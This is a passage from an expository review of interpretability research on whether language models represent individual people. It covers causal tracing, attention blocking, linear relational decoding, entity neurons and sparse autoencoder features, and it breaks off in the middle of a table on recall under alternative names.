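Mancini and Mazzone are both Italians from football, and Bjørndalen and Dæhlie are both Norwegian skiers. In these cases the state seems to have held a type of person, plus a few letters. "John Major" and "Yangon" count as failures because the scoring requires an exact match, but they suggest that the state held something more specific, since the model gave another name for what is probably the same person and certainly the same city. Frequent names came out right more often, but frequent strings are also easier to spell. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hidden states hold something specific for famous people and little more than a type for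 everyone else.

The same technique works on any token, not just names, and Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. They take the hidden state at a word and have the model generate a name from it. For the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the lens gives "Paris" at "Lights" in the later layers and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in the last layer. Neither name appears in the phrase, so the model must have supplied them.

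Their example with people is less convincing. In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the lens produces "Mandelbrot" at "latter", and they conclude that the model has linked the two. But this version of the lens gives the model the sentence as input. It produces "Mandelbrot" at "latter" even before the first layer, when the hidden state contains only the word "latter", so the answer there must come from the sentence.

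### Dates of death

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of 37,539 historical figures and trained a linear probe to predict each person's year of death from the hidden state at the last token of the name. The probe's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was 0.79 for Llama-2 7B and 0.84 for Llama-2 70B. Gurnee and Tegmark warned that the probe may be predicting the year by adding up simpler features.

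Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reanalysed the same figures and found that a simpler feature, the century of each death, is enough to give an R² of almost 1. Within a century, the probe on Llama-2 7B barely ordered people by when they died, with a correlation of 0.12. A high score is therefore compatible with the model representing everyone who died in the same century alike. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations (2026)* gives one reason eras are easy to decode. It shows that how often words for times occur together depends mainly on how far apart those times are, and that this alone produces a readable timeline in word vectors.

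One comparison by Barenholtz does bear on individuals. It covers the 63 percent of figures that have a vector in Wikipedia2Vec, a set of fixed vectors that includes one for each Wikipedia article. Averaging the ordinary word vectors in a person's name gave an R² of 0.65. The vector for the person's own article gave 0.80 because it is specific to the person the name belongs to. Llama-2 7B, given only the name, reached 0.82. By the last token, its hidden state probably contains enough information to identify many of these people, or at least to narrow down a great deal who they are. Barenholtz points out that richer associations with the words in the name could produce the same score. The comparison is also limited to people famous enough to have a Wikipedia article.

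### One person under two names

Sakata and colleagues ran their tests in English, so the results don't show whether a model links a person's names across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency (2025)* found that models rarely give consistent facts about an entity in two languages unless they map its names in both languages to a shared representation.

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied only people. They asked models whether two names belong to the same person, using 601 pairs that do, such as a stage name and a birth name. They also made false pairs from the names of different people, nearly always with the same occupation. They wrote the names in either the Latin alphabet or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi.

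When the question was in English, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 56 percent of the true pairs with names in Latin letters and 28 percent in Devanagari. It rejected almost every false pair in both scripts, so its errors were mainly rejections of true pairs. Gemma-2-2b erred in the other direction, accepting most of the false pairs too.

Qwen's hidden states contained more information than its answers suggested. A probe trained on pairs in Latin letters and tested on pairs in Devanagari, with the question in Marathi, had a balanced accuracy of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier using only the spelling of the two names scored 0.933, so the probe's score alone didn't show that it used more than spelling. Gopal and colleagues then rebuilt the false pairs so that their names were about as similar as those in the true pairs. The spelling classifier's score fell to 0.80, while the probe's fell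 only to 0.91. This is the kind of control needed to answer the topic objection, though a close match in spelling was possible for only 144 of the 601 pairs, and familiarity with the names may still have helped the probe.

Much of this information reached the model's output. Adding the same constant to Qwen's preference for "yes" in every answer raised its balanced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.88. A wrong answer about whether two names belong to one person is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to connect them.

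They also patched hidden states at the second name, replacing those from a failed run in Devanagari with those from a successful run in Latin letters. This pushed the model towards the right answer. If the state identifies a person, a patch from the right person's names should work better than one from somebody else's. It did in Marathi, on 12 pairs, but they found no clear difference in Hindi (15 pairs) or English (24 pairs).

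## Where a model retrieves facts about a person

If the hidden state at the end of a name represents a person, the model should use it to answer questions about that person. Four studies from 2022 and 2023 traced how fairly small models get from a name to a fact, and their findings became the standard account. Later work has kept the outline of that account but complicated most of its details.

### Causal tracing

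Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the important hidden states by running a model three times on the same sentence. With "Barack Obama was born in" and some made-up probabilities, the method works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researcher saves every hidden state. Suppose "Honolulu" gets a probability of 0.60.
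2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial hidden states of the tokens in the name and leaves the other tokens alone. The model loses most of the information about whom the sentence concerns, and "Honolulu" drops to 0.10.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the hidden state saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. Suppose "Honolulu" rises to 0.35.

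With P for the probability of the correct answer, the two quantities of interest are:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25

The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is how much of it one hidden state can undo. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states can restore the answer.

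Meng and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements about people, companies, landmarks and other subjects, all of which the model completed correctly without the noise. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from about 27 percent to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the map stood out, the last token of the prompt in the late layers and the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first was expected because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring the single hidden state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total.

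They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an early hidden state at that token but kept the later MLP outputs there corrupted. The early state lost its effect, so it seems to have mattered mainly as an input to those MLP blocks.

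Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a state that encodes the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. (They also rewrote facts in those layers with a method called ROME. How well that works is a question for later.)

### From the name to the answer

Tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how the answer gets from the name to the end of the sentence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention. They set the match score between a token's key and the query to minus infinity, so the head copied nothing from that token. They blocked attention in several neighboring layers at once, and tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 questions each.

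Blocking the last position's attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the sentence, which contains the relation ("was born in"), reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information from the name.

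The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to the state at the name to see what it contained by that point. They counted how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, far higher than at other positions. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist", which together seem to relate more to the region than to Sukarno himself.

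Geva and colleagues call this buildup enrichment. Most of it comes from the early MLP blocks. Canceling their contributions at the last token of the name cut the share of relevant words by about 88 percent, while canceling attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

The last step is extraction. For 68 percent of GPT-2's questions, the model's eventual answer was the top word in the attention output at the last position in at least one layer. Blocking attention to the name reduced this to 30 percent. In the state at the name, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads did more than pass on the most prominent word. Feeding them unenriched states from early layers instead cut the extraction rate by up to half.

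The heads also seem to store some facts. In 30 percent of the extraction cases in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the name to the answer. An answer about a person may therefore depend partly on these links, and not just on the enriched state.

### What sport does this person play?

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined a single kind of fact much more closely. The team asked Pythia 2.8B which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays: baseball, basketball or American football. They chose athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent, and they admit that this probably let in some lucky guesses.

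One attention head in layer 16 extracted much of the information, mostly from the last token of the athlete's name. Replacing everything from that layer onward with a linear readout built from the head's weights reduced accuracy only from 100 to 98 percent. When applied to earlier layers, the same readout reached about 90 percent accuracy by layer 6.

When the researchers removed the rest of the prompt and gave the model only the name, it could still retrieve the athlete's sport, with slightly lower accuracy. Attention after the first two layers was also largely unnecessary. In the simpler process that remained, the first two layers combine the parts of the name, and five MLP layers turn the combination into information about the athlete. This reduced version was still 85 percent accurate by layer 6.

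The parts alone can't settle the answer. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to expect the same of a Michael Duncan. A model that processed first names and surnames separately would satisfy the equation

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

where f is the output of an MLP block. The Google DeepMind team found that the outputs of most of these blocks were 60 to 70 percent of the way to losing this structure completely. The blocks were responding to particular combinations of names, as they would have to in order to retrieve facts about particular people. The team tried to work out how the neurons do this and, by their own account, mostly failed.

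### Relations as linear maps

The athlete study needed only a linear readout to get from the enriched name to a sport. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how many other relations work this way. Their formula is

predicted output state = βWs + b

where s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, and W and b are specific to a relation such as "plays the instrument". They took eight example subjects and computed how much each number in the model's output state changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average of those eight tables of numbers, and b is the average of what remains after applying W. The constant β makes up for W's tendency to understate the size of the changes.

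They tested 47 relations, including facts about the world, common sense and stereotypes, mainly in GPT-J. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It worked much less well on the name's initial hidden state, before enrichment. For some relations, such as a company's CEO, the model often answered correctly but they found no good linear map.

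Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. Taking o and o′ as the output states for the two men, they computed the change to Davis's state that should make him a guitarist:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the researchers used an approximate inverse, which is more stable. These edits could change the model's answer to "guitar". The researchers counted any edit that did so as a success, so the test doesn't show whether the model still gave the same birthplace for Davis.

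Facts specific to one person have proved harder to read out. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital matched the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time, compared with only 7.5 percent for the map for a person's father.

They suspected that a map works when the answer is already prominent in the state at the name. To test this, they built a general readout from the prompt "X is known for", without using any particular relation. The linear maps tended to work better for relations where this readout ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The table gives their results for facts about people. The first column of figures shows how often the model mentioned the correct answer when writing freely about the person,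 and the second shows how often that answer was in the readout's top five.

| Fact about a person | In free writing | In the readout's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Professional sport | 69% | 36% |
| University | 32% | 0% |
| Occupation | 25% | 12% |
| Father | 11% | 1% |
| Mother | 10% | 1% |

The readout is better at facts that could nearly be inferred from the type of person, such as a sport shared by thousands, than at facts like a father's name, which usually identifies one family. This doesn't prove that the state lacks the more specific facts. Rohweder and colleagues point out that a map for fathers' names has to choose among hundreds of answers, nearly all of which apply to only one person in the data. The model may also retrieve a father's name later, or hold it in a form that a linear map can't read.

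Some high scores also mean little. The map for universities did better than the readout predicted, but the first token of the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

### Newer and larger models

Meng and colleagues found much the same pattern in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT and Llama families, early MLP blocks at the end of the name again had large effects. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention also had large effects.

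Choe and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen stores many facts in attention. But early attention also carries information about the first name to the surname. It seems at least as likely that recall in Qwen depends on early attention for this reason, which could be true even if early attention stored no facts.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined how much processing a name needs before the model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 questions each, such as what Angela Merkel's mother tongue is. They froze the states at the name by copying them from one layer into all later ones, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. This was about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen on average, so enrichment for a given question finishes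 early, as the older account held.

Next they tried skipping some of those early layers, replacing the states at each skipped layer with those from a similar sentence about someone else, such as Bill Gates. They kept only the layers the model needed to answer "German". The answer still required about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial state, so no single layer held the fact. In a third of the Llama cases and nearly four-fifths of the Qwen cases, the model could skip at least one layer between the ones it needed.

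For about 80 percent of the questions, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper, that could produce the same answer. It is unclear whether the model ever uses these backups in an ordinary run.

Two of their results complicate the idea of a finished "person state". When they kept only the final state at the name and replaced the states at all earlier layers with the other person's, Llama answered correctly 56 percent of the time and Qwen 44 percent. In the remaining cases, the model also needed information that later tokens had read from the name at earlier layers. They also inserted the states along each path into a separate prompt to see whether the model would write out the full name. It did so at some point along the path in only 13 percent of the Llama cases and 9 percent of the Qwen cases, so a model can apparently retrieve a fact about Merkel without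 first forming a state from which this method recovers "Angela Merkel". The method is demanding, though, and Morand and colleagues recovered far more names with a cue trained for the purpose.

The athlete study's finding that context hardly matters also needs qualifying, because some facts depend on context, such as which team a player was on in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that in four open models, a date in the prompt changes the state at the subject's last token to fit that year. A second route carries the date directly to the final position. The models use both routes for most questions, and the two contributions add together.

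These findings may not all carry over unchanged to the leading assistants of 2026, which are presumably far larger than GPT-NeoX, the largest model that Meng, Choe, Hochman or their colleagues traced.

### What the method can miss

The effects measured by causal tracing depend on how the researcher corrupts the name. Meng and colleagues added noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the initial hidden states. Noise of only one standard deviation barely hurt the model's answers, so there was little for a restored state to repair. Noise with a different distribution gave smaller effects but a similar map of which states mattered, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of distribution.

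A worse problem for the question of individuals is that noise removes information about the spelling, the type of person and the particular person all at once. A restored state that encodes only "American politician, probably from Hawaii" would still make "Honolulu" more likely, so the trace would look like a success. Patching in the state of another real person is a stricter test, but Merkel and Gates differ in nationality, which is enough to change the mother tongue from German to English. Merkel and Helmut Kohl would be a better pair, with a question about where each was born.

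Some individual traces in Meng and colleagues' paper show how much a model can infer from clues. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was apparently "Madame". In another case, the word "performing" seems to have led it to guess that the subject played the piano. The average over 1,000 facts includes cases like these. Geva, Choe, Hochman and their colleagues all took their questions from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset, so their results share this weakness.

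Different interventions can also give different results for the same component. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs brought back much of the answer, but little changed when Choe and colleagues held the most important attention layers to their corrupted outputs. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this removed 8 percent of the effect, while doing the same to the MLP layers removed 84 percent. They think information bypassed the blocked attention layers. Recall did get worse when they switched off attention across five neighboring layers.

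Results also depend on how many states the researcher patches. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) studied small models and ordinary nouns. Patching several positions together revealed clear information about an object's name in the middle layers, but patching one position halfway through the model had only a weak effect.

### A person or a name

During enrichment, a single position comes to hold many attributes of a person, often before the model reaches the question, and different heads can extract different facts from it. This is roughly what we would expect if the state at that position represented the person, but a lookup keyed to the name would produce the same result. The combination of "Michael" and "Jordan" could trigger a set of associations without anything in the model representing a specific person.

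The bare-name result somewhat favors a lookup. If the model loads facts about "Michael Jordan" when nothing precedes the name, it starts the same way for the basketball player and the statistician, and must use context to tell them apart. It may well be able to, since a date can change the state at a name. Rohweder and colleagues also found that OLMo-3-7B confuses obscure actors with things that share their surnames but aren't actors. For those actors, the surname seems to have had more influence than the full name.

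The tracing and blocking experiments can't tell the two apart because they score only one fact per sentence. The swap test described earlier would help, because it checks whether several unrelated answers about a person change together.

The Google DeepMind team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, the basketball player. They disabled the neurons in the five MLP layers one at a time and measured how much this weakened each correct answer. If one group of neurons recognized his name and retrieved everything about him, those neurons should have mattered for all nine facts. But the neurons' effects on different facts had very low correlations, except for a moderate one between his draft year, 1984, and an Olympic year, 1992, perhaps just because both answers are years. This suggests that Pythia 2.8B retrieves different facts about Jordan by different routes, although the test only measured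 the effects of single neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different result in Qwen2.5-7B, where some single neurons in the early layers each seem to control recall about one entity.

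## Whether single neurons stand for single people

Yona and colleagues call the neurons they found "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell", a term that began as a joke in neuroscience. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a 1969 lecture at MIT, where Jerome Lettvin told a made-up story about a Russian surgeon who removed all the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother. The patient still understood the word "mother" but no longer associated anything with his own. The surgeon then moved on to the cells for grandmothers, which is where the term comes from.

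### Neurons that respond to celebrities

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues later found neurons that looked surprisingly like this. Their patients had epilepsy, and doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In the procedure described in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), the patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each, while the researchers record which neurons fire. The best-known neuron responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 others. Some of these "concept cells" also respond to the person's written or spoken name.

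A neuron that seems to stand for one person can also respond to others. The Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021). *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) describes an Oprah Winfrey neuron that also responded, though more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Responding to both pictures and names is also fairly unusual. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), 314 neurons responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name.

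Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, attribute the extra responses to learned associations. One neuron they describe fired at Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. A rival account is that some of these neurons respond to visual resemblance. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind it showed each picture only once, and that the neurons fired too late for visual processing.

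Testing a neuron with a hundred pictures can't establish that it responds to only one person. Rey and colleagues report that these neurons typically respond to 1 to 3 percent of the pictures. If that rate held for 10,000 things a patient could recognize, each neuron would respond to at least 100 of them. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers choose pictures that matter to the patient. Quian Quiroga himself doesn't think these neurons are grandmother cells, although *Commentary: The Value of Failure in Science* (2020) argues that they are.

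Artificial networks have similar neurons. In 2021 a team at OpenAI reported "person neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One responded to Donald Trump in photographs, drawings and written text, and more weakly to people close to him, such as Mike Pence.

### Choosing a neuron for each entity

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons in language models that each stand for a single entity. They chose 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known subjects. The entities were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. For each one, they gave the model short phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

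Some neurons are more active than others on any text, so they first measured each neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts. They then converted its activation for the entity into a standardized value, z, and ranked the neurons by a stability score:

z = (activation − generic mean) / generic standard deviation

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The mean and standard deviation in the second formula are over the phrases about one entity. These are made-up values for three neurons and two phrases:

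| Neuron | z for each phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 4 and 16 | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| C | 2.00 and 2.02 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 404 |

Neuron A ranks above neuron B because it is more consistent, as the researchers intended. But neuron C ranks above both, although its response is only a fifth as strong, because its two values happen to be almost equal. Some coincidences like this seem likely, because Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million neurons and Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity. They acknowledge that using so few prompts can make the choice of neuron unstable.

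In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of the top neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues point out that the model's design doesn't require this. But the score may favor early layers. In those layers, the hidden state at a name contains little information about the surrounding phrase, so it differs less between "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and neurons that take it as input will tend to look consistent.

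The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron stays inactive for other entities, so a neuron that responded to every famous name could score high for all of them. But the 200 entities had 197 different top neurons between them, so that didn't happen here.

### Suppressing a neuron and turning it on

The first causal test multiplied a neuron's activation by a number that fell from 1 to −3. For Barack Obama's neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2, multiplying by −3 reduced the model's normalized score on facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppressing each one substantially reduced recall about its own entity without making the model break down.

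Yona and colleagues call this evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, but that claim is too strong. Multiplying by zero would remove a neuron's contribution, whereas multiplying by −3 makes the neuron add the reverse of its usual pattern, three times as strongly, which could cancel what other neurons have added about Obama. The model might still answer quite well if the neuron were absent. This could partly explain why Google DeepMind's team, which disabled neurons instead, found no sign of such a neuron for Michael Jordan. The two teams also studied different models.

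In a second, more impressive test, Yona and colleagues took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", replaced the name with "X", and set the hidden state at "X" to an average over many entities. Then they activated the Obama neuron at that position. They counted the model as correct if the first token of a correct answer was among its top five predictions, and they reported results for the 109 questions it got right with the real name present. With the average state alone, the model got 1.8 percent of these right. Activating the correct entity's neuron raised this to 63.3 percent, while activating another entity's neuron left it at 1.8 percent. Activating the top five neurons instead of one hardly improved the result.

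For each entity, the researchers tried nine settings for the activation strength, from 1 to 200, and used the best one. At 200, the neuron's activation is 200 times as far from its average as the real name would put it, a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce. They acknowledge that choosing the best setting probably inflates the success rate.

A search through half a million neurons also needs a good control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The wrong-neuron control is a reasonably good answer here. If any strong push could bring out the right name, another entity's neuron should have worked more often than 1.8 percent of the time. So the Obama neuron really does seem to give the model access to several facts associated with Obama. (In a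 separate case study, the researchers also changed the model's answer about his spouse.)

### Is it the person or the word?

Yona and colleagues think these neurons encode "canonical entity identity" rather than particular tokens, because the same neuron usually ranks first when a name changes form. Neuron 10,941 still ranked first for most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama". "FBI" and the bureau's full name shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts.

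These published examples rule out a neuron that responds only to one exact sequence of tokens. They are much weaker evidence about people, because Obama is the only person among them; the acronym belongs to an organisation and the translated name to a city. A better test for people would be, for example, whether a neuron that responds to "Michael Jordan" also responds to "His Airness", which shares no words with his name and doesn't translate it.

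The full list of neurons in the paper raises more serious doubts. Only 26 of the 48 neurons for people (54 percent) passed the suppression test, compared with 68 percent of those for places. Three of the 26 are for the gods Krishna, Rama and Thor. Another five are for "David", "Francis", "Jacob", "Paul" and "Peter". A phrase like "The origin of Peter" gives almost no indication of which Peter it means, so the neuron may just respond to a common first name. The neurons for George Washington, Elizabeth II and Muhammad Ali all failed the test.

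Some entities also share a neuron:

| Entities | Shared neuron | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Layer 2, number 17,460 | Troy only |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Layer 1, number 7,726 | Both |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Layer 2, number 10,473 | Both |

The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so the obvious explanation is that these neurons respond mainly to "Troy", "Japan" and "Madrid". The top neuron for Helen of Troy is apparently the one for the city. Suppressing a single neuron impairs recall about both Madrid and a football club based there, even though they are different entities.

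There is one counterexample. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" also end in the same word but have different top neurons, so an earlier word in the name can make a difference. (Only the neuron for New Mexico passed the suppression test.)

No two people on the list share a surname, so the list can't show whether the same thing happens with surnames. Trump was also a weak control for Obama. If suppressing neuron 10,941 damaged recall about Michelle Obama just as badly, it would look more like a neuron for the surname or the family. If recall of her birthplace and career stayed intact, the case that the neuron is specific to Barack Obama would be much stronger. Facts about their marriage wouldn't be a fair test, since they involve both people.

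Yona and colleagues didn't test namesakes, which would be a harder test. The phrases used to find the neurons don't indicate which person is meant, so for "Michael Jordan" the procedure would return one neuron for both men. A researcher would have to add descriptions before the name to see whether that neuron responds to only one of them.

The experiments didn't test obscure people either, and a model can't have a separate neuron for every person it has learned about. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, while English Wikipedia alone has more than a million biographies. A land surveyor mentioned in one newspaper article is very unlikely to have her own neuron. Facts about her, if the model has any, would have to depend on combinations of neurons that also respond to other names.

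### Weaker results in other models

Post-training hardly changed the neurons. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron as in the base model, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. The newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker causal results. Its Obama and Trump test was so noisy that the researchers also reported one with London and Paris.

The results for other model families are much worse:

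| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing the target's neuron also affected the control entity. The top neurons in these four models tended to be deeper and spread over more layers. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might be responsible, but they didn't test this. Because the method looks for single neurons, it could also easily miss a model that uses a small group of neurons for each person.

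### The argument over what neurons mean

Whether any neuron could stand for one person depends partly on whether neurons have single meanings. For several years most interpretability researchers thought they usually didn't, and Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. The standard example of a neuron with more than one meaning was one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

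In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on the CLIP study and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of these poles have one main function and about another 7 percent have two related functions.

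The estimate depends heavily on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. He would call this one job with offshoots, which seems fair, but the neuron could instead represent a topic in which Trump is the most prominent figure. The Aniston neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow raises a similar doubt.

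The broader argument has critics. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work.

A companion paper a month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several that matter. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations studied increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

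So a model relies mainly on a relatively small share of its neurons for any one token, but that share still contains many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This makes it less plausible that a large model represents a person mainly with a single neuron, although the study didn't examine names separately.

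In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what makes them respond. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model is completing a fact about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is completing one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

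The John neuron clearly stands for a name. Even if Cammarata is right that nearly all neurons are this easy to understand, many that look like person neurons could be name neurons. The John neuron is close to the model's output, where it helps choose the next word, so it doesn't show what Yona and colleagues' early neurons do. But the shared neurons they found for "Troy" and "Madrid" suggest that early neurons can behave similarly.

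Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons have some understandable connection to the fact. This fits Yona and colleagues' results much better for Llama-3.1-8B, where injection worked for only 5 of 40 neurons, than for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Features for famous people

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for individuals, because the features they find can each combine many neurons. Anthropic has used them to find features for millions of concepts in Claude Sonnet, including famous people. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* explains that these features respond to the same concept across languages and in images, and that amplifying one changes the model's answers. A feature for a person that behaved this way would represent more than the spelling of a name.

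The feature could still represent a topic rather than a person. Features for related things lie close together. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is near features for San Francisco and California. A feature that seemed to represent the physicist Richard Feynman might also respond to his colleagues or to quantum electrodynamics. Researchers could test for this with the same checks needed for Yona and colleagues' neurons, by measuring how the feature responds to relatives, namesakes and close colleagues, then suppressing it and seeing which people the model can no longer recall facts about.

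The absence of a feature is harder to interpret. The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder has, and these tend to represent things that are common in its training text. For the same language model, a larger autoencoder might have a feature for a minor politician whom a smaller one represents only with features for "politician" and "Ohio".

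## Whether facts attach to a name or to the person

The French DJ David Guetta also releases music as Jack Back. A model that represents him as one person should give the same birthplace whichever name the question uses. If it answers correctly only when the question uses "David Guetta", it may have stored the birthplace with that name, or it may never have connected the two names. Sakata and colleagues found that the hidden states for an entity's different names often fall into the same cluster, but a fact learned under one name may still be unavailable under another.

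### The same question under another name

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models about the same facts under different names. Their dataset, RedirectQA, combines Wikipedia redirects with 14,672 facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. A redirect is an alternative title that leads to the main article, as "Jack Back" leads to the article on Guetta. Wikipedia sorts redirects into categories, so the researchers could tell a pseudonym from a misspelling. The alternative names include birth names, married names and pseudonyms, but also abbreviations of organisations, so the results don't cover only people.

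Across 13 models, changing nothing but the name often changed whether the answer was right. Small differences in spelling did less damage than a switch to an alias or an abbreviation. In a preliminary test on a related dataset, the open model Pythia-12B answered 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name:

| | Right under the main name | Wrong under the main name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
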